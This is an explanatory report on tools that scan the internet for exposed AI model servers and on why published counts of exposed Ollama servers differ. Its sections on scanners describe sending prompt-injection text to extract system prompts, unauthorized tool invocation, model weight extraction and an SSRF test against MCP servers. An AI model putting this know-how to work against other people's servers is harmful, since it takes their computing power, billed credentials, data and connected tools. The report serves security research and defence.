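# Scanners that find exposed AI model servers: misuse risk, disclosure and governance

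## What is an exposed model server, and why can finding one help both sides?

A model server is a program that runs an AI model and answers requests over a network. Companies, universities and hobbyists run their own to keep their data in-house or avoid paying a provider for every request. A server is exposed when any computer on the public internet can reach it, and open when it also answers without requiring a password or key. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) counted 320,102 exposed AI services of various kinds. People find these servers with scanners, tools that contact many network addresses or query an index of them. An owner can use a scanner to discover a server that a colleague exposed by mistake, and a thief can use the same scanner to look for unprotected computing power, credentials or data.

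### How a request reaches a model

A machine on the internet has an IP address, a number that other machines use to send it data. One machine may run a mail program, a website and a model server at once, so each program listens on its own numbered port, which identifies the program the data is meant for. A program's API (application programming interface) is the set of requests it accepts and the form each request must take.

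One example is Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware. Its documentation shows a request with a few lines of text that give the name of a model and a prompt. The server loads the model into memory if necessary, runs the prompt and returns the answer. According to Ollama, the local API does not require authentication, so nothing in the request identifies the sender. The same API accepts requests to download, copy and delete models, so a stranger who can send prompts can generally send those too.

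The missing password does little harm as long as only the machine itself can connect. After an ordinary installation, Ollama listens on port 11434 at 127.0.0.1, the "loopback" address (or localhost) that every computer uses to connect to itself, so other machines can't reach it.

Suppose a developer rents a cloud machine with a good graphics processor, installs Ollama and wants three colleagues to use it. Their connections fail, so the developer finds the OLLAMA_HOST setting in the documentation and changes it to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every network interface the machine has. The colleagues can now connect, but so can anyone on the internet if one of those interfaces has a public address and no firewall in front of it. *Expose Ollama on the Network* (2026), a tutorial from the hosting company centron, explains that this one variable turns an unauthenticated local API into an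 unauthenticated network API.

Whether the change exposes the server to the internet depends on the surrounding network. A home router normally drops connections that nobody inside requested, and many offices have a firewall that does the same, so the setting may be harmless on one desk and public on another. Ollama will look the same to the developer either way. A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 can also be reachable from the internet, because Ollama's documentation explains how to use tunnelling services such as ngrok, which carry traffic from a public web address to a local port. An owner who checks only the listening address will then draw the wrong conclusion, which is one reason defenders want to see their machines from outside.

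### Exposed, open and vulnerable

The developer could put Ollama behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives each request first and passes it on only if the sender gives a valid password. The server would still be exposed, since anyone could reach the proxy, but it would no longer be open. Many published counts don't distinguish exposed servers from open ones. A password that anyone can guess leaves a server effectively open, and Zenity Labs, a security research group that has monitored decoy AI servers, names weak or default keys as a significant risk for one of the programs described below.

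The developer's server has an insecure configuration, or misconfiguration, which means an operator has set up working software in a way that lets outsiders use it. The software does what its documentation describes. A software vulnerability, by contrast, is a flaw in the program itself that lets someone do what the program should refuse. Known vulnerabilities usually get a public identifier called a CVE number.

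Ollama servers have been at risk both from a software flaw and from the lack of a login. In 2024 the security company Wiz found a flaw, CVE-2024-37032, that let a remote attacker run their own code on some Ollama servers. According to Wiz's *Probllama*, the company reported the flaw on 5 May, and Ollama's developers committed a fix about four hours later and released a corrected version on 8 May. The fix did not close servers that operators had left open, because the corrected Ollama still has no login. Wiz considered the lack of authentication a critical issue in itself and advised against exposing such tools without a protective layer in front of them.

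Later figures show that the two problems only partly overlap. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports 12,269 exposed Ollama servers, of which roughly 1,000, or about one in twelve, still ran a version with the 2024 flaw. An update would fix that flaw, but the other servers didn't have it and were still on the public internet.

A server can also be vulnerable without being exposed. NCC Group's *Technical Advisory Ollama DNS Rebinding Attack CVE-2024-28224* describes a flaw that gave attackers full access to Ollama's API even when the owner had never made it public. A malicious site changed the IP address its domain name pointed to, so that the victim's browser sent the site's requests to the local machine. Ollama also fixed this flaw in a new release.

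The difference between a vulnerability and a misconfiguration matters mainly because it determines who can fix the problem. A software maker fixes a vulnerability once, and everyone who updates gets the fix. Only the operator, or someone who controls the operator's network, can correct a misconfigured server, so fixing them all takes thousands of separate corrections by people who may not know they have a problem. Makers still have some influence, because they choose the software's default settings.

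### What four common programs do by default

Three other programs often come up alongside Ollama. LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests from an organisation's applications to models at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. LangServe is a library that developers use to turn applications built on the LangChain toolkit into network services. OpenClaw is an agent system whose gateway connects a model to chat channels and tools. None of these needs to run a model itself, but a stranger who gains access to one can use the models it connects to.

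| Program | Where it listens by default | Port | Does it ask for credentials by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, ordinary installation | Local machine only | 11434 | No |
| Ollama, official container | All interfaces | 11434 | No |
| LiteLLM | All interfaces | 4000 | Only if the operator sets a key; the current quickstart sets one |
| LangServe, sample server | Local machine only | 8000 | No; the developer must add a login |
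| OpenClaw | Local machine only; all interfaces in a detected container | 18789 | Yes |

Ollama has two rows because published accounts of its default settings conflict. Hou and colleagues write that it exposes its API publicly by default, while Zenity Labs and *Silent Brothers* describe a local default. *Silent Brothers* is a study of exposed Ollama servers by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, which runs a search engine for internet-connected devices. Ollama's documentation supports a local default for ordinary installations. But many people run Ollama in a container, a package that holds a program with everything it needs and isolates it from the rest of the machine. Wiz found in 2024 that the container version listened on all network interfaces.

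That alone would expose only the inside of the container. Exposure beyond it comes from "publishing" a port, which links a port on the host machine to one in the container. The start command in Ollama's *Docker* publishes port 11434 without restricting it to the local machine, and Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* warns that publishing is "insecure by default" because it makes the port available to the outside world. A host firewall may not help, because traffic to published ports passes through Docker's own forwarding rules, and OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that an operator has to block it there. Hou and colleagues are therefore wrong about the ordinary installation but close to right about the container. LeakIX believes that most people deploy Ollama through Docker with default settings, in which case most operators get the public default.

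Whether a LiteLLM gateway requires a key can depend on which of its instructions the operator follows. LiteLLM's *CLI Arguments* gives 0.0.0.0 as the default listening address, and its *YAML configuration* marks the master key, the password for the whole gateway, as optional. Without that key, the gateway listens on every network interface and accepts requests without a password. By contrast, the installation in LiteLLM's *Quickstart* generates a long random key and will not start without one.

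An older edition of LangChain's *LangServe* page leaves authentication to the developer. Its sample server listens on localhost, but its one-line command for deploying to Google's cloud includes an option that admits callers without credentials. A developer who copies that command and adds no login has an open service as soon as it is deployed.

OpenClaw is the strictest of the four. It requires a login even on the local machine, and it won't start on an address reachable from other machines until the operator has configured a login. These defaults make accidental exposure harder, but Zenity Labs reports that misconfigured deployments still often end up exposed and unrestricted.

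### What the owner can lose

The most obvious loss is computing power. A stranger who sends prompts to an open server gets the answers, while the owner, as SentinelLABS points out, pays for the electricity and hardware. A stranger's batch of spam may also delay the owner's own requests, because Ollama by default processes one request at a time for each model and queues up to 512 more.

The bill can be much larger with a gateway such as LiteLLM, because it holds the owner's provider keys, the credentials that OpenAI or another company uses to bill the owner. An intruder doesn't need to steal these keys, since any request that an open gateway forwards is charged to the owner's account. A spending limit may not contain the damage. LiteLLM warns that its global limit does not work when the gateway runs without a database, so a gateway with a $100 cap keeps serving requests past $100. Anyone who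 obtains the master key has full administrative access, which is why LiteLLM's *Security Best Practices* recommends a private network and a proper store for secrets.

Exposed servers can leak both data and models. SentinelLABS could read some servers' standing instructions (system prompts) directly from their API responses. If an operator has connected a model to internal documents, an outsider may need no technical skill to get at their contents and could simply ask for a summary of the project roadmap. A company's own fine-tuned model can also be valuable, and LeakIX notes that a caller can copy it off the server using Ollama's upload function. In a 2024 scan, Wiz found private models that were not in Ollama's public library.

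The potentially worst loss is control over connected tools, since an intruder can use a model that runs code or changes files to do the same. SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the Ollama servers it observed advertised tool-calling. That figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama's label means that a model can write a well-formed request for a tool, and another program has to carry out the request. The danger is more direct with an agent gateway such as OpenClaw, which serves chat and tool calls through a single port. Its documentation tells operators to treat a credential that works for chat as a full-access secret.

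### Dual use

A tool or piece of knowledge is dual use when it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends without being altered. Export control uses the term for goods with civilian and military uses, and it fits scanners well. For example, an owner's security team can request the Ollama version a server runs to find forgotten test machines, and a researcher can do so to count how many servers still lack a fix. An attacker can send the same request and get the same reply to learn which flaws are worth trying.

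Defenders who watch the traffic also have difficulty telling researchers from attackers. Zenity Labs acknowledges that benign researchers and bug hunters use many of the techniques its decoys recorded. It suspected a malicious campaign because of the volume of requests and because other security services had already flagged most of the busiest senders. The prompts themselves were innocuous, and "hello" was among the most common. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a ready-made alarm for security teams, goes off when Ollama accepts a connection from an external address, so a colleague working from home would presumably trigger it too.

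Scanners are dual use, but so are web browsers, so that fact alone does not tell us what to do about them. We would need to know, among other things, a public scanner's marginal effect, meaning how much easier it makes an attack than the attacker's next-best means would. If that means is nearly as good, withholding the scanner deprives defenders of some benefit but barely hinders attackers.

Who should be told depends on the problem. The developer with the open cloud machine should be told privately, because publishing the machine's address could lead attackers to it. Someone who finds a flaw in Ollama itself should tell its developers first, and eventually all its users, so that they can decide whether to update.

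Finally, it is unclear what can be governed. Software makers control defaults, cloud companies control some of the networks, and the operators of device search engines decide who may search their indexes and for what. But none of them controls a home machine on which someone changed a setting a year ago and forgot about it.

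## How does a scanner find and identify AI services?

A stranger can find the developer's open Ollama server by scanning addresses where an AI service might run and seeing which ones respond. The scanner then identifies the software, checks whether it requires credentials and lists the models or tools on offer. Some scanners then score the risk.

Four public tools cover different parts of this sequence. Cisco built one for a 2025 study of exposed Ollama servers. Julius, which the security company Praetorian released in January 2026, identifies the software at an address the user already has. AIMap, which the security company Bishop Fox released in April 2026, covers every step and adds attack tests. SpooNMAP, an older port scanner from the security consultancy TrustedSec, gained checks for AI services in August 2026.

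### Collecting addresses

A scanner can search directly by trying to connect to a chosen port on one address after another. IPv4 has about 4.3 billion addresses, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the program ZMap could check one port on all of them in under an hour. At that speed, one machine would need more than seven years to try all 65,536 ports on every address, so it makes sense to start with the default ports of popular programs.

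SpooNMAP scans networks directly. TrustedSec wrote it for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. It combines masscan, which finds open ports very quickly, with Nmap, which connects to those ports and reads what the services send back. Even this light contact can disrupt a network, and the tool's developer crashed his own virtual network several times with masscan before he found a safe speed. According to Spohn (2026), in *SpooNMAP Grows Up*, the August release limits masscan to 1,000 packets a second inside a client's network. For small and medium jobs it uses Nmap alone, which is faster and more reliable at that size.

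Device search engines such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA do this work for their users. They connect to addresses continuously and store what each service returns, such as its headers, page title and greeting text ("banner"). Anyone can search these records without contacting the servers. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) write in *InferD* that internet-wide scanners index AI services within hours of deployment. Cisco's tool found 1,139 Ollama servers through Shodan, more than 1,000 of them in the first ten minutes.

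AIMap also starts with Shodan. It comes with 32 preset searches, including four for MCP servers, which give AI models access to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol. According to the project's README (Bishop Fox, *AIMap*), users can limit a search to a range of addresses, such as one company's network.

An index is never complete or fully up to date. Cisco points out that Shodan misses hosts that are behind firewalls or whose owners have opted out, and may fail to recognise a server if a proxy removes the headers that identify it. Shodan data cited by longform.social put 79.8% of confirmed Ollama servers on the default port, 11434, so searching only that port would miss about one in five. Entries also go out of date. Of a set of MCP servers that Padilla confirmed in July 2026, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

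MCP servers are especially hard to find because they have no standard port, and many run on cloud platforms under hostnames that a scan of IP addresses won't reveal. Padilla therefore combined eleven sources, including code repositories, software package registries, MCP directories and public logs of the hostnames on newly issued web certificates, as well as Shodan, Censys and FOFA.

A scanner still has to confirm the matches it finds in an index. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan and sent each one the opening message of an MCP session. Only 7,973, or 28%, gave a valid reply. The others may have gone offline or never been MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of the confirmed servers and found only one mistake.

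### Identifying the software

Some programs are easy to identify. The root page of an Ollama server, for example, displays the text "Ollama is running". For others, a scanner has to combine weaker signs. Hou and colleagues compiled a catalogue of default ports, page titles, response headers and, where available, hashes of favicons, the small icons that browsers show beside page titles. They tested their searches on known servers and refined them until the results looked right.

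A port number alone is weak evidence of which service is running, because several services share the same default port and operators can change it. Praetorian's *Julius* documentation lists nine services that use port 3000 by default, six that use port 8000 and five that use port 8080.

The bigger difficulty is that many programs copy OpenAI's interface, which lets developers switch an application from OpenAI to their own server by changing little more than an address. Cisco found OpenAI-style paths on 88.89% of the endpoints it discovered. LiteLLM, vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama all return similar replies to the same request for a list of models, so a scanner that relied on these replies could tell that an AI service was running but not which one.

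Julius deals with this by checking for specific signs as well as the generic one. Praetorian's *Introducing Julius* explains that each service has a short definition file containing requests to send and rules for the response. The rules cover the response's status code, content type, headers and text, and a rule can require that something be absent. Each definition also has a specificity score from 1 to 100.

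Julius can identify a LiteLLM gateway that runs without a key on port 8000 instead of its usual port 4000. It uses the port as a hint and first tries the definitions for port 8000, including the one for vLLM. The gateway might match vLLM's rules for the form of the model list and for a header that mentions Uvicorn, a Python web server that vLLM uses. But all the rules in the vLLM definition have to match, so it fails if the gateway has no version page like vLLM's. The LiteLLM definition matches because the gateway's health report contains field names unique to LiteLLM. The generic "OpenAI-compatible" definition also matches, but Julius lists LiteLLM first because its definition has a specificity of 85, compared with 30 for the generic one.

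AIMap's creator, Aashiq Ramachandran, explained in Help Net Security's *AIMap* that the scanner also tries framework-specific paths before the generic check. At the time, it had no dedicated signatures for Triton, LM Studio, llama.cpp or Jan, so it reported servers running these programs as generic inference endpoints.

Specific signs can still be wrong. Praetorian tested Julius against real servers in March 2026 and had to repair 14 definitions, according to the changelog in *Julius* (2026). Julius had mistaken some SGLang servers for Ollama because SGLang, a rival to vLLM, can imitate Ollama's interface. The Ollama definition now also requires a "families" field in the model list, according to *Julius v0.2.0*. Another rule was supposed to detect DeepSpeed-MII but matched every application built with FastAPI, a general Python toolkit for web services. Five definitions relied on header rules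 that never worked over HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's transfer protocol, so Julius could miss those services without showing an error.

FastAPI could also mislead researchers, because many FastAPI applications have nothing to do with AI. Hou and colleagues included 4,526 FastAPI services in their count of exposed AI services.

One of Cisco's signs looks doubtful for a similar reason. Cisco treated the Uvicorn header returned by many apparent Ollama servers as supporting evidence for Ollama. Ollama is written in Go and does not use Uvicorn, so the header more likely comes from a Python program in front of Ollama or imitating it.

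Honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to record visitors, deliberately reproduce the details that scanners look for. Hammouchi and Lenzini's InferD returns plausible model lists and answers drawn from prepared text, without running a model. Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge that a visitor can expose it by sending a prompt with a checkable answer. However, *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) presents an Ollama decoy whose more interactive version calculates simple sums and repeats words on request. It also waits about as long as a real server would, including 52 to 54 seconds when a visitor asks for a model that is not yet in memory. This decoy would probably pass the test in Cisco's tool, which sends a prompt whose correct answer is a number such as 4.

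### Fingerprinting from the answers alone

Cisco advises owners to change default ports and remove names such as "Ollama" from headers. These changes defeat simple searches, but a patient visitor may still be able to identify the software from the model's answers.

The method relies on rounding. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. A language model performs so many calculations that these differences can occasionally change a word in its output. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The model gave "Yes" a probability of 38% on one combination of software and graphics processor and 56% on another, which was enough to change the answer.

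The researchers ran three small models on 30 such combinations and trained a classifier on the answers. With the models' randomness switched off, the classifier identified the inference engine (vLLM or one of three rivals), the processor and a lower-level software component without error. About 10 prompts were enough to identify the engine reliably, and as few as 113 were enough to identify all three. With randomness on, average accuracy for the engine fell to between 76% and 80%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though the researchers collected 50 answers to each prompt.

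This is a poor way to search the whole internet, because the visitor must already know the model and its system prompt and build a reference copy of every combination being considered. It is more plausible against a single valuable target, and removing a header won't prevent it.

### Checking for credentials

A scanner checks whether a server is open by sending a request without credentials and reading the status code, the three-digit number at the start of the reply. A 200 means the request succeeded, a 401 means the server requires valid credentials, and a 403 means the server refuses the request. Ramachandran told Help Net Security that a 200 from a path such as the model list means the endpoint is "truly wide-open". After a refusal, AIMap reads a header in the reply to determine whether the server requires a password, an API key or a token.

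A 200 status code describes the result of one request, not the whole server, so his reading of it is too strong. Suppose a company runs Ollama behind a reverse proxy that requires a password for prompts but lets anyone read the model list. A scanner that checks only the list gets a 200 and reports an open server, even though a stranger can't send prompts.

The opposite mistake, reporting an exposed server as protected, is more dangerous. Ollama accepts requests through both its own paths and OpenAI-style ones. If the proxy protects only the OpenAI-style paths, a scanner that tests one of them gets a 401 and reports that authentication is in place. Anyone can still use Ollama's own paths to run prompts and perhaps delete models. An owner who trusted the report would leave the server exposed.

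Hou and colleagues took 158 paths from the documentation of 15 frameworks, tested them on a sample of each type of service, and found inconsistent access control among the services. AIMap could not detect mixed access settings when Ramachandran spoke to Help Net Security, but he planned to add this. Cisco's more cautious rule treats a 401 or 403 response as a sign that access controls are "at least partially enforced".

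Status codes can also be misleading in simpler ways. Some websites return a 200 and an ordinary web page for any path, so many of Julius's rules also check the content of the reply. A 403 may come from a firewall that blocks the scanner's address but admits others.

Julius does not try to log in, and its README, Praetorian's *Julius* (2026), lists a login requirement as a common reason it fails to recognise a service. But a refusal can be distinctive enough to identify the service. For example, Julius recognises Amazon Bedrock by the 403 error that Bedrock returns to callers without credentials.

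### Listing models and scoring the risk

Once a scanner has identified the software, it can usually request a list of what the server offers. Ollama returns the names of its models, and an MCP server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. This list helps to distinguish servers that are merely open from those a stranger can use immediately. Of the 1,139 servers in Cisco's study, 214 (18.8%) had a model that answered. Most of the others had no model available, although Cisco warns that a stranger might be able to upload one.

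An inventory can reveal more than the owner would expect. Cisco found custom models whose names alone identified the organisation running them. The problem is more serious with PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about one's own documents, which requires no login by default. Julius recognises it by requesting its list of documents, which includes their filenames. Reading the list is technically harmless, but a filename such as "redundancies-2027" would itself reveal a secret.

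AIMap turns such findings into a risk score from 0 to 10. A lack of authentication adds 4 points, and exposed models add 1. Having ten or more tools adds 2 points, and each tool that can run code adds 1. An unencrypted connection adds half a point. Dangerous combinations, such as a code-running tool on a server without authentication, add further points. An MCP server with no authentication, no encryption and a dozen tools, one of which runs code, would score 8.5, which AIMap classes as high.

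Errors in the credential check carry over into the score. If neither of the two proxies described above uses encryption, the server with a public model list but protected prompts would get a medium score of 5.5, with 4 points for missing authentication, 1 for exposed models and 0.5 for the unencrypted connection. The server that strangers can use through Ollama's own paths would get only 0.5 if the scanner relied on the protected paths. Anyone who dealt with the highest scores first would then secure the server with protected prompts before the one that strangers can use.

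The score also combines the risk that strangers will misuse a server with the risk to its owner. AIMap adds 2 points for an "uncensored" model, meaning one that rarely refuses a request. Such a model makes the server more attractive to a stranger who wants to misuse it, but it is a poor indicator of what the company could lose. The formula leaves out the value of the data behind a tool. Bishop Fox says that scores above 7 typically indicate conditions that attackers have actively targeted, but does not explain in its README how it chose the weights.

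SpooNMAP uses a much simpler scale. It rates an exposed AI service as high risk if the scan came from outside the network and medium if it came from inside.

### Five depths of contact

Scanners differ in how far they go once they have found a possible server. There are five depths of contact:

1. Looking up an index. The user reads records that a device search engine has already collected, and the server receives nothing new.
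2. Connecting. The scanner checks whether a port answers and may read its greeting.
3. Reading descriptive data. The scanner requests information such as the software version, the model list or the descriptions of tools.
4. Sending a prompt. The server runs its model for the visitor, which uses the owner's computing power.
5. Testing an attack. The scanner tries to make the server do something that its owner would not want, such as revealing its system prompt or running a tool for a stranger.

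The table places the four tools and two others on this scale. Williams (NCC Group) proposed a set of AI scripts for Nmap in June 2026, and Padilla built Corvus to test MCP servers.

| Tool | Latest version or stage | Source of addresses | Deepest contact with AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's tool | Proof of concept, 2025 | Shodan | Sends a prompt |
| Julius | 0.2.0, March 2026; 63 definitions | The user | Reads descriptive data |
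| AIMap | No numbered releases | Shodan; Censys optional | Tests attacks |
| SpooNMAP | Release of 25 August 2026 | Direct scanning | Reads descriptive data, then gives the user a command for going further |
| Nmap scripts | Proposed June 2026 | The user | Sends one prompt unless the user turns this off |
| Corvus | Used in July 2026 | Eleven sources | Tests attacks |

When a scanner sends a prompt, it goes from requesting information about a service to using it. Answering a one-line sum uses very little of the owner's computing power, but the reply shows that strangers can use the model, which is what someone who wants free computing power needs to know. The reply also gives researchers firmer evidence than a model list, which is why Cisco sent a prompt of this kind.

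The tools' own labels do not reliably show where this line falls. Cisco says it chose Shodan to avoid "active probing", but its tool then sends a test prompt to each server it finds. *NSE submission* (Williams, 2026) describes the proposed Nmap scripts as "read-only by default", although one of them may send the prompt "hello". The scripts do not call any tools on MCP servers. Praetorian calls Julius "passive fingerprinting" in one place and "active probing" in another. The second is more accurate because Julius sends requests directly to its targets, although Praetorian says the tool submits no prompts and changes nothing on the server.

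AIMap may send attack prompts while it is still identifying services. Bishop Fox's *Meet AIMap* describes discovery and fingerprinting as read-only and says that attack tests run only after the operator has chosen them and confirmed the target. But AIMap identifies services partly with Nuclei, a program that sends requests from templates, and the README lists five custom templates for this purpose. One of them tries to extract a server's system prompt using common forms of prompt injection, which is text designed to make a model disregard its instructions. According to the README, an ordinary scan runs the custom templates against live hosts. If that includes the extraction template, AIMap sends attack prompts before the operator has selected any attack.

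The optional tests go further. *Introducing AIMap*, Bishop Fox's launch announcement, lists "unauthorized tool invocation" and "model weight extraction" (copying the model itself) among them. The product page calls these "authorization boundary testing" and "model weight exposure verification". The product page's milder terms fit a tester who stops as soon as the weakness is clear, but the announcement's blunter terms better describe what a test may make the server do.

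Padilla's work with Corvus shows that an attack test can provide evidence of a vulnerability without taking data. He tested 414 MCP servers and reported 68 vulnerabilities. In one case, he tested whether he could trick a server into contacting an internal Amazon service that may hold credentials. The server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3, which Padilla took as evidence that it had attempted the connection. In another, a change in response size confirmed that he could interfere with database queries, and he kept none of the data. Even so, these tests made other people's servers do things their owners had not intended.

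SpooNMAP looks for Ollama, Gradio, KoboldCpp and OpenAI-style servers, but leaves it to the user to send them a prompt. TrustedSec's *SpooNMAP* lists open AI interfaces among the findings the program reports. Spohn adds that each such finding comes with a command the tester can copy to prove that the server "talks back", so the user can send a prompt within seconds. The program goes further with some other equipment, and one of its scripts captures password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack) from server-management hardware.

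Praetorian uses Julius as one stage of a longer process in its testing platform. Nmap finds open ports, a program called Nerva identifies ordinary services, and Julius identifies AI services. Two more programs, Augustus and Aurelius, then attack the AI services. Others can build a similar chain because Julius can write its results in a format that other programs read automatically.

### What language models do in these tools

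Scanners make little use of language models to find and identify servers. Julius compares replies with fixed rules, and AIMap uses preset searches, templates and ordinary web requests. Fixed rules take little computing power to run on thousands of servers, and when one gives a wrong result, a developer can find and correct the faulty line, as Praetorian did with its Ollama definition.

Most documented uses of language models come after identification. Users of AIMap can add an Anthropic key to get AI analysis of attack results. In Praetorian's platform, Augustus first tries more than 46 fixed attack patterns. When those run out, Aurelius runs what the company calls "AI-driven attacks" that adapt to the target.

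Language models can also operate scanners. A writer at HackerTarget let one choose and run Nmap scans in an isolated test network, and concluded that the model probably adds very little for people who already know Nmap. The writer saw more promise in giving a model ten or twenty tools and having it choose among them, work out the commands and make the results readable.

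## How many AI services are exposed, and why do the counts differ?

Published counts of exposed Ollama servers run from about 1,100 to about 300,000. Much of the gap comes from what researchers chose to count. Some counted every address they saw over most of a year, while others counted only the servers they could access on a single day. Totals for "AI services" vary further because researchers don't agree on which programs belong in that category.

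### Totals for all AI software

Hou and colleagues found 320,102 exposed services from 15 programs in FOFA's index on 20 April 2025, of which 155,423 were Ollama. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found AI-related software exposed on 267,915 servers in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 nine months earlier. The two totals are similar in size but include different software. Of Censys's servers, 113,926 run n8n, a workflow automation platform that Hou and colleagues did not look for. n8n isn't a model server, though an exposed copy can still be a serious risk because it stores credentials for the services it connects to.

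The 63% rise probably reflects at least some real growth. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Censys saw exposure of industrial control systems rise by only 4%, so better scanning in general is unlikely to explain the rise. Censys may still have become better at recognising AI software in particular.

### Counts of Ollama servers

Ollama allows a closer comparison because so many people have counted its exposed servers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counts them on a single day. The newsletter insecurestack (2026), in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, searched Shodan seven months later. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes a scan by the security company Intruder, which chose its targets by searching public certificate logs for hostnames that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". Cornelißen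 (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, summarises the newest count, by the security company Rapid7. The largest count is in *Bleeding Llama* (2026), in which the data security company Cyera announced a flaw in Ollama.

| Source | Date | Where the addresses came from | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | FOFA | Index entries for Ollama | 155,423 |
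| Cisco | 2025 | Shodan | Servers | 1,139, of which 214 answered a prompt |
| Censys | September 2025 | Its own scan of all ports | Hosts on one day | 21,100; 10,600 without suspected decoys, of which 1,500 answered a prompt |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, published January 2026 | Their own scans | Different hosts over the whole period | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Its own continuous scan | Servers without authentication | 12,269 |
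| insecurestack | April 2026 | Shodan | Hosts | Over 25,000 |
| longform.social | 11 May 2026 | Shodan and Censys | Deployments | 25,000–30,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not stated | Servers | About 300,000 |
| Marr | 2026 | Certificate logs | Servers | About 5,200, of which 1,652 answered a prompt |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Rapid7's scan | Open servers | 7,675 |

Cyera gives no source or method for its figure of 300,000 Ollama servers, so it deserves little weight. The number is close to Hou and colleagues' total for all 15 programs, which someone may have mistaken for a count of Ollama servers, but nothing in Cyera's account confirms this. Shodan and Censys data from the same month show about a tenth as many.

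### From 175,000 hosts to about 25,000 a day

The SentinelLABS total covers 293 days, so it isn't directly comparable with the one-day counts. Over that time, the scans recorded Ollama on a host 7.23 million times, or about 24,700 times a day. If they recorded each reachable host about once a day, roughly 25,000 hosts were reachable on an average day.

*Silent Brothers* does not give the scanning rate, so "once a day" is an assumption. The study's figures on how long hosts lasted allow a test of it:

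| Group of hosts | Approximate number | Observations per host | Average observations per day, all hosts in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen more than 100 times (13%) | 22,800 | 241 | 18,800 |
| Seen 2 to 100 times (51%) | 89,300 | 19 | 5,700 |
| Seen once (36%) | 63,000 | 1 | 215 |

The long-lived hosts in the first row averaged 241 observations in 293 days, or 0.82 a day. They may have been offline during some scans, so the scans must have covered them at least that often. If the scans covered all hosts at the same rate, no more than about 30,000 (24,700 divided by 0.82) were reachable at a time on average.

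If the scans visited each host more often, the same number of observations would imply fewer hosts. At two visits a day, the average would be only about 12,300 hosts, and the long-lived ones would have been online about 41% of the time. That is possible, but the one-day snapshot from Censys suggests a rate closer to once a day. It found 21,100 hosts in September 2025, within the months SentinelLABS describes, and that count matches the daily observations if the scans saw each host about 1.2 times a day. Both figures rely on Censys's scanning, so they could share errors, such as counting the same decoys.

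Short-lived hosts account for much of the difference between the daily and cumulative totals. More than a third of the 175,108 hosts appeared only once, and they add just 215 observations to an average day. The once-a-day assumption is weakest for this group. A server online for two hours has about a one in twelve chance of appearing in a daily scan, so the scans probably missed many brief exposures.

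Changing addresses, by contrast, inflate the cumulative total. Scanners generally recognise a host by its IP address, and many internet providers give a home a new one from time to time. A home machine that received a new address every week would look like about 42 hosts over 293 days. SentinelLABS places 56% of the hosts in fixed-access telecom networks, a category that includes consumer internet providers, so address changes could account for many of the brief sightings. They have little effect on a one-day count.

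### What an index entry represents

Hou and colleagues found 155,423 Ollama services without monitoring them for 293 days, so such turnover can't explain their figure unless FOFA kept many old entries. Their test suggests it did not. Of 384 randomly sampled Ollama entries, 309 (80%) responded to at least one request. If the sample is representative, about 125,000 services would remain after removing the entries that didn't respond.

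Duplicate entries are a better explanation. FOFA indexes domain names as well as IP addresses, so one machine can appear under many names. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 AI services under a single domain that led to only two IP addresses. Cloudflare and Akamai were among the largest hosts in their data, and both relay traffic to other people's servers, so an entry at one of their addresses may not represent a separate machine.

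The port data support the same explanation. Hou and colleagues report just over 32,000 services on port 11434 without encryption. Ollama doesn't encrypt connections itself, so a server exposed directly on its default port should be in this group. That number is much closer to the Shodan and Censys counts. Many of the other 120,000 or so entries may be web addresses that lead through proxies to a smaller set of machines, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how many.

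Differences in searching also account for an apparent 22-fold increase in Shodan's numbers, from the 1,139 hosts Cisco reported in September 2025 to the 25,000 insecurestack reported. insecurestack concluded that better indexing could not explain the increase, but Censys found 21,100 hosts in the same month as Cisco's report. If the Censys count is roughly right, the great majority of the "new" servers were already online then, and Cisco's search missed them.

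The two Shodan searches also differed slightly. insecurestack used Shodan's product label, while Cisco looked for Ollama's name on the default port. Censys found over 25% of Ollama servers on other ports, some with numbers one or two digits away from the default, and suspects that some owners hoped to hide their servers this way. Searching only the default port would explain a modest shortfall in Cisco's count, but far less than a twentyfold difference.

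### Decoys counted as real servers

A census will often count decoys as real servers if they imitate Ollama well enough to fool an attacker. Censys became suspicious because over half of the Ollama hosts in its snapshot were in one Amazon network. More than 70% of Amazon's hosts appeared to run 49 or more services each, while no host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, ran more than 26. Few real machines run a model server alongside dozens of unrelated programs, but general-purpose decoys often appear to. When Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, its count fell from 21,100 to 10,600.

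*Silent Brothers* describes no such filter. If half of its daily population were also decoys, the estimate of 24,700 would fall to about 12,400, close to the 12,269 open servers LeakIX found in February 2026. The match may be partly coincidence, since the share of decoys could have changed between the studies, but it weakens the case for a real population of 25,000.

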